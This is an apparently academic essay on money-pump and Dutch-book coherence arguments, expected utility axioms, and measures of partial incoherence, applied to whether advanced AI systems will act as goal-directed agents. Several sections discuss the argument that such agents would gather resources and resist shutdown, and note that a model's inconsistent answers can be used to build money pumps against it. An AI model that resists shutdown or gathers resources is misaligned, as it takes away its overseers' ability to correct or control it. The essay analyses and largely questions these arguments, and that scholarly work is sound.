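A robot that refused all three offers would keep its red battery and its cent. But this robot reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept the third offer because it prefers green to red, so the second offer is a choice between blue and green, and it would take blue. The first offer is then a choice between a blue battery and a red battery minus a cent, so it pays the cent. A longer version of the same scheme takes over a million dollars from an agent whose preferences don't change as it gets poorer.

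The argument assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, since losing to a better-informed trader needn't be irrational. It also assumes that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later, though only at points it can reach without having already made a mistake. Each preference has to be strong enough that the agent would pay something to satisfy it. Another important assumption is that the agent considers only the options still available when it decides, ignoring any it has already turned down.

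Gustafsson also assumes that whether an agent is rational doesn't depend on luck. If its preferences would force a sure loss in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if no trader ever walks into the loading bay. This is a reasonable view of rationality, but what the robot will actually do, and how much it will lose, depends on how likely it is to meet a trader.

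### The four axioms

Money pumps are supposed to support the axioms behind a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

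- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, when the remaining chance leads to the same C in both cases.
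- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

The theorem contains nothing about traders or losses. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

The money pump for independence works even on someone whose preferences aren't circular. Suppose a person prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

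Now suppose the person holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning the coin toss. A trader offers to go away for a dollar. If the person refuses to pay and the ticket wins, the trader will offer $1 million in place of the toss, and the person knows they would accept. Refusing to pay therefore turns the ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the ticket minus a dollar. So they pay, although they could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

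Continuity is harder to defend. Someone might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse to accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person will pay the same sum to remove a risk of death whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. A trader can therefore get the money for almost nothing, but the person's risk of death does fall, so the trade isn't a sure loss.

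### Dutch books

A similar result covers degrees of belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true, at a price in dollars equal to its degree of belief in the statement. The Dutch book theorem states that if the agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability, someone can offer it a Dutch book that it will accept.

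There are three probability axioms to check. The first rules out negative degrees of belief. If an agent's degree of belief in something is −0.1, it will pay someone 10 cents to take a ticket from it, plus $1 if the thing is true. The second requires a degree of belief of 1 in a certainty. If the agent's is 0.9, it will sell for 90 cents a ticket on which it is sure to pay $1.

The remaining axiom is that if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the robot's degree of belief is 0.3 that today's only delivery will come in the morning, 0.3 that it will come in the afternoon, and 0.5 that it will come at all. The robot buys the morning and afternoon tickets for a total of 60 cents and sells the whole-day ticket for 50 cents. Its winnings on the tickets it bought always equal its payout on the ticket it sold, so it loses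 10 cents whether or not the delivery comes. If its degree of belief for the whole day were 0.7, the trader would reverse every bet and make the same profit.

The converse theorem states that if an agent's degrees of belief satisfy the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at its prices can lose it money in every case. Each bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero according to the agent's own probabilities, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so no such set exists.

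Similar results cover how an agent changes its beliefs when it learns something. None of them constrains what the agent wants, so a robot with flawless probabilities can still have circular preferences, such as preferring battery A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The argument about capable agents

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid vulnerabilities that waste its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). Someone with circular preferences among cities will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. Avoiding this requires a consistent ranking of the cities, but any consistent ranking will do. Yudkowsky presents this argument as part of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to the same picture of a rational agent.

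The conclusion about AI requires one more premise, that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way they care about and better in none. As Thornley (2023) reconstructs the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*, agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose such strategies, so sufficiently advanced agents will look like expected utility maximizers. People who make the argument often add that such agents would probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

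The second premise has some intuitive support. If people could see that a much more capable system was wasting money, the system could presumably see it too, and stop.

### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that looking like an expected utility maximizer doesn't constrain an agent's behavior. For any policy that doesn't randomize, one can define a utility function over whole histories that is 1 if every action is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility.

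This is much like Turner's objective that assigns 1 to the history that actually happens. It works for a robot whose motors twitch according to a fixed list of random numbers. It also works for the robot that spends $9 trading in cycles, if its utility function gives the highest value to the history in which it makes exactly those 900 trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

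Shah also suggested imagining a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict the result of everything it does. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about probabilities, so in that world they require little more than that preferences be transitive. It would be very surprising if transitivity alone implied that the system was dangerous.

Gustafsson answers the part about circles by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Having a red battery after three pointless swaps doesn't count as different from having had it all along, so the robot's circle is irrational after all. But a trained network might care about differences that it isn't rational to care about.

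In a discussion of Shah's argument, one defender of the original reasoning answered that training would eliminate these strange preferences. Reinforcement learning usually scores results, so a policy that goes in circles scores worse than one that doesn't, and natural selection works on animals in the same way. Another participant replied that this supplies the premise Shah found missing, a reason to think that outcomes matter to the agent. Shah never denied that such reasons exist, and thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems. Shah's objection is that these reasons come from facts about training and about what people want to build, not from the theorems.

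Ronny Fernandez tried to restore the connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function is the shorter way to predict it. We can predict a great deal about a chess program from the four words "it tries to win", whereas a utility function for the twitching robot has to list all the twitches. This distinction is useful, but it depends on how simple the utility function is, and both agents are equally coherent.

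### An agent that won't compare

Thornley objects to the first premise, arguing that none of the cited theorems shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing a worse strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't refer to worse strategies, and the Dutch book theorem covers only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a policy for acting on observations isn't worse than any alternative if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

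Completeness is a stronger condition than it appears. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still don't prefer either, they have a preferential gap, as philosophers call it, and their preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the egg and the egg plus a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, even though the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

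A trader can try to exploit the gap. The egg's owner swaps it for the album, which they don't like any less, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, which they don't like any less than the album. They have lost a dollar. But they didn't have to accept either swap. Thornley points out that they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

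The rule also never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose it gives up the egg and later must choose between X and Y. If X is worse than the egg, the rule requires it to take Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then both would be worse than the egg, and an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have given up the egg.

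Gustafsson had considered this kind of rule and rejected it. Once the egg is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost, and it shouldn't influence a choice between two things that the agent can still have. Without the rule, a trader can force a loss. As before, the trader leaves as soon as the owner accepts an offer:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
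4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks ending up with the album minus $1, with no chance of anything they prefer to the album, so a cautious owner would accept the third. At the second offer, they might choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. Refusing the first therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything they prefer to the egg minus $1, so they accept the first offer and pay the dollar.

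An owner who followed Thornley's rule would refuse the second offer after refusing the first, because the egg minus $2 is worse than the egg minus $1. For the same reason, they would refuse the fourth offer after refusing the third. They would end up with the egg or the album and lose nothing.

Gustafsson may be right that a rational agent has no reason to honour its earlier refusals. But the argument predicts how AI systems will behave only if advanced agents don't follow a rule of honouring them, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't. The rule takes only some memory, requires no sacrifice by the agent's own standards and protects its money. This objection also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the standard form of independence, because they assume complete preferences. The money pump for circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it is unaffected.

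Shah replied to Thornley with a short theorem of the disputed kind. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no one can pump money from the agent, it can't be willing to pay to move from one world to a second, pay again to move to a third, and then return to the first for free. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only such cycles. Shah acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, since the function assigns a price to every move.

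### Whether immunity is worth the cost

The philosopher Adam Bales questions both premises. An agent can avoid sure losses without satisfying continuity, so it can be unexploitable without maximizing expected utility in the standard sense. For example, an AI system might regard infinitely many people suffering as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of it, however small the reduction. It isn't obvious that a capable system would avoid such preferences.

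Bales also doubts that advanced systems will avoid every possible money pump. Companies face strong competition, yet their boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. If boards like this survive, either few people are able to exploit them or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

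An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Consistency doesn't protect an agent against fraud, threats or people who know the stock market better, and the effort of becoming consistent could instead go into defending against those. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also intractable when the world is described in detail.

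An inconsistent agent may not want a consistent successor. If the robot with circular preferences designs a robot that ranks red above blue and blue above green, the new robot will pay to swap a green battery for a red one. The old robot prefers green to red, so it would see this as paying for a worse battery.

A natural reply is the weaker claim that developers and competition will push AI systems away from common, large losses, even if some circular preferences remain in areas where nobody trades. Bales accepts a version of this claim, in which systems come to resemble expected utility maximizers more closely than they otherwise would, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly treats coherence as a pressure on agents, because an agent that already cares about something does better by its own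 standards if it stops working against itself.

This weaker claim is plausible, but the pressure makes an agent more consistent in pursuing whatever it already cares about. If a robot usually but not always prefers being off, removing the inconsistency may just make it switch itself off more reliably.

### Exploitability is a poor guide to goals

Several very different robots have an exploitability of exactly zero:

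- One refuses every trade and never moves. It may have circular preferences among batteries, but no trader can use them.
- One can't compare being on with being off, follows Thornley's rule and accepts either.
- One is the earlier robot that always prefers being off.

The robot that loses 3 cents a lap is more exploitable than all three, yet its regret on the job is zero.

An agent can therefore become less exploitable without becoming more goal-directed. The robot could stop trading in a circle by reversing its preference between any two of the batteries, losing one of those preferences, or refusing to trade. Each change would reduce its losses to zero without affecting what it does about its off switch. A more precise measure of partial incoherence wouldn't change this, because the agents that differ most in behaviour can all score zero.

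We need further assumptions about a coherent agent's utility function to predict that it will avoid shutdown or gather resources. Its utility has to depend on results in the world, such as whether a parcel arrives, which rules out Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Defining utility over states of the world instead of histories may not be enough, since a sufficiently detailed state can contain a record of everything that led to it. Some of the results also have to be far enough in the future that the agent must keep running to bring them about, since a robot whose utility depends only on its next movement has no use for a second battery.

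The agent must also prefer those results to what would happen if it were off. If it had a preferential gap between the two, it could accept shutdown without going against any of its preferences. If the agent is imperfect, staying on or gaining the resource must also be worth more to it than the loss it tolerates.

The power-seeking theorems supply some of these assumptions by attaching rewards to states and counting permutations, which raises the problem of deciding which permutations are likely. Evidence about training could also supply them, since developers often reward AI systems for results. Showing that an agent cares about distant results and needs to stay on to achieve them is already most of the argument that it will avoid shutdown. The expected utility theorem then mainly adds how the agent weighs risks, such as whether it would accept a 1% chance of being shut down for a better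 chance of delivering the parcel.

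## Theories of small and bounded exploitability

The Dutch book theorem only distinguishes agents that can be made to take a sure loss from those that can't. It therefore doesn't settle whether an agent that traders can exploit only a little must be nearly consistent. Answering that question first requires a way to measure how exploitable an agent is.

### The price of inconsistent beliefs

Suppose an agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.60 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.45 that it won't. As before, it trades tickets that pay $1 at prices equal to its credences. A trader sells it both tickets for $1.05 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, so the agent is sure to lose 5 cents.

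That figure depends on the size of the tickets, since with $1,000 tickets the loss would be $50. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the amount at risk. The agent has $1.05 at risk, 60 cents on one ticket and 45 cents on the other. The trader has 95 cents at risk, 40 cents on the first ticket and 55 cents on the second. The sure loss is 4.8% of the agent's amount at risk, 5.3% of the trader's, and 2.5% of the two combined.

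The choice between these similar-looking percentages can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a second agent knows that a parcel will come from exactly one of ten suppliers and assigns each a credence of 0.11.

| Credences | Agent's risk | Trader's risk | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.45 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Ten of 0.11 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
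| 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 | 33.3% | 42.9% | 16.7% |

The agent with ten suppliers is nearly twice as incoherent as the agent with the weather forecast if we measure incoherence by the agent's own risk, but about a fifth as incoherent if we measure it by the trader's risk. The second figure is lower because the trader has to put up $8.90 to make 10 cents.

The last two rows come from *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999). Each agent has credences in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and its credences add up to 1.5. Against the agent whose credences are all 0.5, the trader has to sell all three tickets to be sure of a profit. Against the other agent, the trader needs to sell only the first two tickets, for $1.30 in total. The trader then risks 70 cents for a sure profit of 30 cents, a better return than selling all three.

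A trader with little capital cares about the return on the trader's own risk, while an agent that wants to protect its savings cares about its own. The combined measure has a different advantage, which is that it tells us how far the agent's beliefs are from coherent ones. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, writes it as

L = max over bets b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

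Here pᵢ is the agent's credence in event i, 1ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the trader buys, which is negative if the trader sells. L is the largest profit the trader can guarantee per dollar of total stakes.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, L is also the smallest number ε for which some coherent set of probabilities is within ε of each of the agent's credences. To prove half of this, suppose such a set exists. If the agent traded at those probabilities, every bet would have zero expected profit under them. The agent's actual prices differ from them by at most ε, so the trader's expected profit is at most ε per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most ε per dollar staked.

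In the weather example, L is 0.025, and the coherent probabilities 0.575 and 0.425 each differ from the agent's credences by 0.025. So if a trader can take at most 1% of the total stakes, each of the agent's credences is within 1 percentage point of its counterpart in a coherent set.

### Steps towards coherence

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that agents who can't be fully coherent should still try to come close. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes the result Staffel relies on, which is that any incoherent credences can be nudged towards coherence in some way that is sure to make them both more accurate and less exploitable.

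On the combined measure, exploitability falls as the agent moves all its credences towards the same coherent set. The profit that a fixed set of bets guarantees changes linearly with the agent's prices, and it is zero or less at coherent prices. So if the agent moves a fifth of the way, no trader can guarantee more than four fifths of the old maximum.

This works for any coherent target, but the gain in accuracy requires a well-chosen one. Suppose the agent with the weather forecast moves to 0.575 and 0.425, the nearest coherent probabilities. Its inaccuracy, measured as the sum of squared errors, falls from 0.3625 to 0.36125 if it rains and from 0.6625 to 0.66125 if it doesn't. If the agent instead moves a fifth of the way towards certainty that it won't rain, to 0.48 and 0.56, its sure loss falls from 5 cents to 4, but its inaccuracy rises to 0.584 if it rains. Konek argues that Staffel's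 strategy needs amending if it is to show that such moves make credences better at guiding action. One reason for caution is that an agent can, as in this example, become harder to exploit while getting worse at deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Repairing one belief at a time may not reduce exploitability. Suppose the robot with a credence of 0.3 in a morning delivery, 0.3 in an afternoon delivery and 0.5 in any delivery that day also has a credence of 0.5 in no delivery. A trader can make 10 cents from three $1 tickets, so L is 3.3%. The robot then raises its credence in any delivery to 0.6, to match the sum of 0.3 and 0.3, but leaves its credence in no delivery at 0.5. The trader can now make the same 10 cents from two tickets, so L rises to 5%.

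Learning can also increase incoherence. Suppose the original robot finds out that a parcel came but not when. It updates by dividing its credences in a morning and an afternoon delivery by 0.5, its earlier credence in a delivery. Both become 0.6, and L rises from 3.3% to 10%. If it had learned that no parcel came, the same rule would have made these beliefs perfectly coherent. Babic objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, since the evidence that happens to arrive can determine which agent ends up more coherent.

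The robot could have avoided the problem by dividing its credence in each delivery by their sum, 0.6, to get 0.5 for each. Schervish and colleagues prove a related result about bets that a trader cancels if some condition isn't met. If an agent's credences in three exclusive outcomes add up to less than 1, it can price such a bet by dividing in this way without increasing the trader's best rate of profit. For example, if its credence in each outcome is 0.3, it could price a bet on the second outcome, given that the first doesn't happen, anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.57, and dividing gives 0.5. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) look for a general standard for updating that applies whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

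### Inconsistent purchases

Economists have similar measures for choices. Suppose a robot buys its own spare parts. In the first week, batteries cost $2 and wheels cost $1, and it buys four batteries and two wheels. In the second week, batteries cost $1 and wheels cost $2, and it buys two batteries and four wheels. It spends $10 each week, although it could have bought the other week's bundle for $8.

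If more parts are always better, no utility function fits these choices exactly. In the first week, the robot chose the first bundle when it could have bought the second and had $2 left, so it must strictly prefer the first. Its choice in the second week implies the opposite preference.

Sydney Afriat's efficiency index, from the early 1970s, measures how much waste we must allow before the contradiction disappears. We count a purchase as evidence that the agent prefers it to another bundle only if the other bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which the remaining evidence is consistent (strictly, the supremum, since the evidence may be consistent only just below it). The robot's index is 8/10, or 0.8.

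Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure what a trader could take instead. A trader who starts with four batteries and two wheels sells them to the robot for $10 in the first week and buys two batteries and four wheels on the market for $8. In the second week, the trader sells those for $10 and buys back the original bundle for $8. The trader ends up with the same stock and $4 more. In general, for a cycle of n purchases, where the agent buys bundle xₖ at prices pₖ, the money pump index is

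Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

with the first bundle following the last. The robot's index is 4/20, or 20%.

#### A utility function that nearly fits

Afriat's index comes with a theorem that says what an imperfect agent resembles. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a proof. The evidence is consistent at level e if and only if there is a continuous utility function U, which increases with every good, such that for every purchase

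U(xₜ) ≥ U(x) whenever pₜ·x ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ).

The agent never passes up a better option that would have saved it more than a fraction 1 − e of its spending.

For the robot, one such function is the smaller of 2b + w and b + 2w, where b is the number of batteries and w the number of wheels. Both bundles have a utility of 8. In the first week, a bundle's price is 2b + w, so nothing that costs $8 or less can have a utility above 8. The same holds in the second week, when the price is b + 2w. The robot therefore behaves like a maximizer of this function that wastes 20% of its money. But *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that bundles costing between e times the agent's spending and the full amount may still be better than the one it chose.

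#### When the two measures disagree

Afriat's index and the money pump index can lead to opposite conclusions about the same consumer. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a consumer who makes three purchases, which for one choice of their parameter cost 1 cent, 1 cent and $1. A trader could take 98% of the total, yet Afriat's index is 1, as it would be for a perfectly consistent consumer. The preference cycle depends on two purchases where the consumer could have bought another bundle for exactly the same price. If any waste is tolerated, however small, these two purchases no longer count as evidence of a preference between the bundles, and the cycle breaks. The index is then unaffected by the third purchase, where the consumer paid $1 although the first bundle was available for a hundredth of a cent.

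Andrews points out that if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, and the consumer always spends the whole budget, such ties have probability zero. An index of 1 then means the choices are consistent.

A large pump doesn't always indicate irrationality either. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the example of a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs $1, and two units of each when each costs $2. A trader could lose $2 in the first round and gain $4 in the second, for a net gain of $2. But the second purchase might be for a holiday, when the consumer wants more of both goods.

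They therefore also consider a trader who may not lose money in any round, and prove that the most this trader can take equals two other quantities. The first is the amount by which the consumer overpaid, under the utility function that makes this amount smallest. The second is the least total utility, net of spending, that the consumer gave up by not choosing better bundles within its budget. For the robot, all three are $4. The total pump thus measures how far the consumer is from maximizing utility, much as L measures how far beliefs are from being coherent.

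Averages over separate pumps lack this property. In another of their examples, a slight change to one of three purchases removes two of the four violations but raises the average pump from 1.5 to 2. The average is also hard to compute. With 26 purchases, Echenique, Lee and Shum count more than 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove that the general problem is computationally hard. The total pump of Lanier and colleagues can be computed with just a linear program.

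### Nearly maximizing expected utility

Fitting some utility function is a weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone has $30 that can only be spent on tickets for a fair coin toss. Each winning ticket pays $1. Heads tickets cost $2 and tails tickets cost $1. The person buys 12 heads tickets and 6 tails tickets, which gives an equal chance of receiving $12 or $6.

For the same money, they could have bought 6 heads tickets and 18 tails tickets, for an equal chance of $6 or $18. Any expected utility maximizer who knows the coin is fair and likes money would prefer that to what they bought. Yet Afriat's index is 1, because a single purchase can't be inconsistent with itself. Some utility function that treats heads tickets and tails tickets as different goods fits it perfectly.

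*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures how much the odds must be distorted to make an agent's choices fit expected utility. An agent is within e of expected utility if all its choices maximize the expected value of one utility function, allowing it to misjudge the relative odds of any two outcomes by a factor of up to 1 + e in each choice. The utility function must be concave, which rules out risk-seeking.

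The person with the coin would have to think heads at least twice as likely as tails, so e is 1. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that e is the same if we suppose instead that the agent misperceives relative prices, or that its utility for money changes from one outcome to another. The person might have read the two tickets as costing the same, or might value money twice as much after heads. We can't determine from the choices alone which kind of error the agent made.

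Any set of choices is within some e of expected utility, so only the size of e is informative. It depends on the agent's worst choices, so a single careless choice can make an otherwise careful agent look very inconsistent. Echenique, Imai and Saito suggest checking for this by dropping one or two choices and recalculating e.

### How small losses add up

These measures all apply to a fixed set of bets or purchases. They leave open how often a trader can repeat the exploitation.

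The robot with circular preferences among batteries loses only 3 cents a lap, but after 10,000 laps it has lost $300. If its owner gives it a lifetime allowance of $5 for swaps, it can't lose more than $5, even though its preferences are still circular. A robot that keeps a log might notice after 100 laps that it keeps ending up where it started, and refuse to continue, having lost $3. But if it learns only about these three batteries and has similar preferences among 1,000 other sets of parts, a patient trader can take another $3,000.

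A low loss per trade doesn't limit the total loss, and a robot that notices each mistake may still lose a lot if it doesn't generalize. A spending limit gives the strongest guarantee, but it doesn't show whether the robot's preferences are close to consistent.

### Logical induction

The best-developed theory of exploitation that eventually stops deals with beliefs about mathematics. An agent with coherent probabilities has to be certain of every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved yet, and no real reasoner can meet this standard. If an agent is unsure of a theorem, someone who knows it can sell the agent a losing bet.

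*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the requirement that a reasoner never be exploitable with one that a computer program can meet. Each day, the reasoner posts prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true. A separate process slowly publishes proofs.

The traders are computer programs whose running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

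We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the statements, except the assignments that the proofs published so far rule out. A trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days and all remaining assignments, its net worth never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. In effect, it makes unlimited profits from a limited investment. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

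For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the proof appears, each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the reasoner by gaining 50 cents a day forever. If the reasoner instead corrects its price after a million days, the trader's profit stops at $500,000 and doesn't count as exploitation.

The criterion therefore permits any finite run of errors, even absurd prices for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor.

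In the long run, however, the price of every statement must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, which gives every provable statement a probability of 1. A logical inductor also learns patterns before proofs are found. If a fast program generates an endless list of theorems whose proofs take longer and longer to find, the inductor eventually gives each new theorem a high probability on the day the program produces it.

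None of these results gives a time by which the property it guarantees must hold. A real agent runs for a finite time, and any finite record of prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor's. So we can't predict anything about the agent's behaviour during that time from the criterion alone. We would need to know how fast its algorithm learns. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm is too inefficient to use in practice.

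*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that the particular limit on the traders' running time isn't crucial. The original paper adds that a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner. Some limit has to exist, though, so a trader with far more computing power than the criterion allows might still be able to exploit the reasoner.

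In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using their rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A rate scores an agent's current beliefs, which the logical induction criterion can't do.

### Whether repair is worth the cost

An agent that loses money through inconsistency doesn't always gain by becoming consistent, because the repair can cost more than it saves. Suppose a trader visits the robot once a year and completes 100 laps before the robot notices, for an annual loss of $3. If an engineer charges $500 to fix the robot's preferences, the repair takes 167 years to pay for itself. If a million copies of the robot share the flaw and the trader can visit them all, they lose $3 million a year, far more than the $500 repair. Software that many people use is closer to the second case, because its developer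 can correct every copy at once.

Full coherence can take a lot of computation. Andrews's linear program runs in time polynomial in the number of events and the number of possible combinations of outcomes, and just 50 logically unrelated yes-or-no statements have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. An agent with millions of beliefs can't check them all against each other.

Andrews suggests a more modest approach for language models, in which developers would generate small batches of betting or shopping problems, measure how inconsistent the model's answers are, and penalize that inconsistency during training. This could be cheap because it needs no known correct answers or human ratings, but each batch tests only the beliefs or choices it contains.

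Andrews stresses that the penalty isn't enough by itself. A model could avoid it by being certain of one arbitrary but consistent story about the world, and would then make terrible forecasts. Developers therefore have to reward accuracy as well. Andrews cites a case in which training a model to forecast real events also made its forecasts more consistent, although consistency wasn't the aim. In such cases, training that developers wanted to do anyway also reduces inconsistency.

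Bales points out that an inconsistent agent loses nothing unless it meets someone able to exploit it. Echenique, Lee and Shum call their trader a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. To money-pump the robot that buys spare parts, a trader has to know in the first week what the robot will buy in the second, and at what prices. Two old receipts show only that someone with that knowledge could have made $4.

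AI systems may be easier to exploit than people in one respect, because a trader can put thousands of questions to a copy of a model and learn its inconsistencies before offering it a single bet. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that language models' inconsistent answers are enough to construct Dutch books and money pumps. The trader would still need a model that controls money and accepts bets from strangers. A developer who gave a model that much freedom could reduce the risk with a spending limit, which is far easier to impose than coherence.

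I think Bales is right that the pressure towards consistency is strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. Agents face that risk when they make many similar trades with people who can study them, such as when they set prices or place orders. The risk hardly applies to shutdown, since few people can offer an agent a series of swaps between being on and being off.

### What a slightly exploitable agent resembles

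If a trader who knows all of an agent's credences can take at most 1% of the total stakes, the agent's beliefs are within 1 percentage point of coherent ones. That is close enough for most purposes, but not for rare disasters. An agent might give a disaster a 1% chance when its probability under the nearest coherent beliefs is almost zero, or the reverse. If the disaster would destroy 100,000 units of value, that difference of one percentage point changes the expected loss by 1,000 units.

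If an agent's purchases have an efficiency index of 0.99, some utility function fits them with at most just over 1% waste. If its choices between gambles have a small e, they fit expected utility with slightly distorted odds. So a slightly exploitable agent resembles a consistent one in the choices measured, provided the measure has a theorem of this kind. The money pump index for a single cycle has no such theorem, and neither does total loss, which could be low because the agent never met a trader.

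The theorems don't determine which consistent agent the robot resembles. The robot was on during both weeks, so the utility function for its batteries and wheels would fit its purchases equally well if we added or subtracted 100 for being switched off. So even perfectly consistent purchases of spare parts are no evidence about what the robot would do with an off switch.

To learn about shutdown, we would have to include it among the choices. Suppose the robot could also buy hours switched off, and its index was still 0.8. If it spent $10 on parts when a day off would have cost $7, the utility function that fits its choices can't rank the day off higher. If the day off would have cost $9, the function may rank it higher, and the robot may have passed it up by mistake.

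## Measurements of consistency in people and language models

Economists have used real shoppers' receipts to measure how inconsistent people are. Shoppers leave hundreds of receipts, which are messier than the two in the example of the robot that buys spare parts.

### Shoppers and savers

Echenique and colleagues applied their money pump index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between 1991 and 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and looked for pairs of periods in which a household's choices were inconsistent, meaning that it bought each period's basket when it could have afforded the other.

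About 80% of the households contradicted themselves at least once, but the contradictions were few and small. The median number was two, out of 325 pairs of periods. By exploiting a contradiction, a trader could typically have taken about 6% of what the household spent in the two periods. Afriat's efficiency index averaged about 0.97. For a household with the average food budget of $213 per period, 6% of two periods' spending is about $26. Two such contradictions would cost it about $50 over two years, out of roughly $5,500 spent on food.

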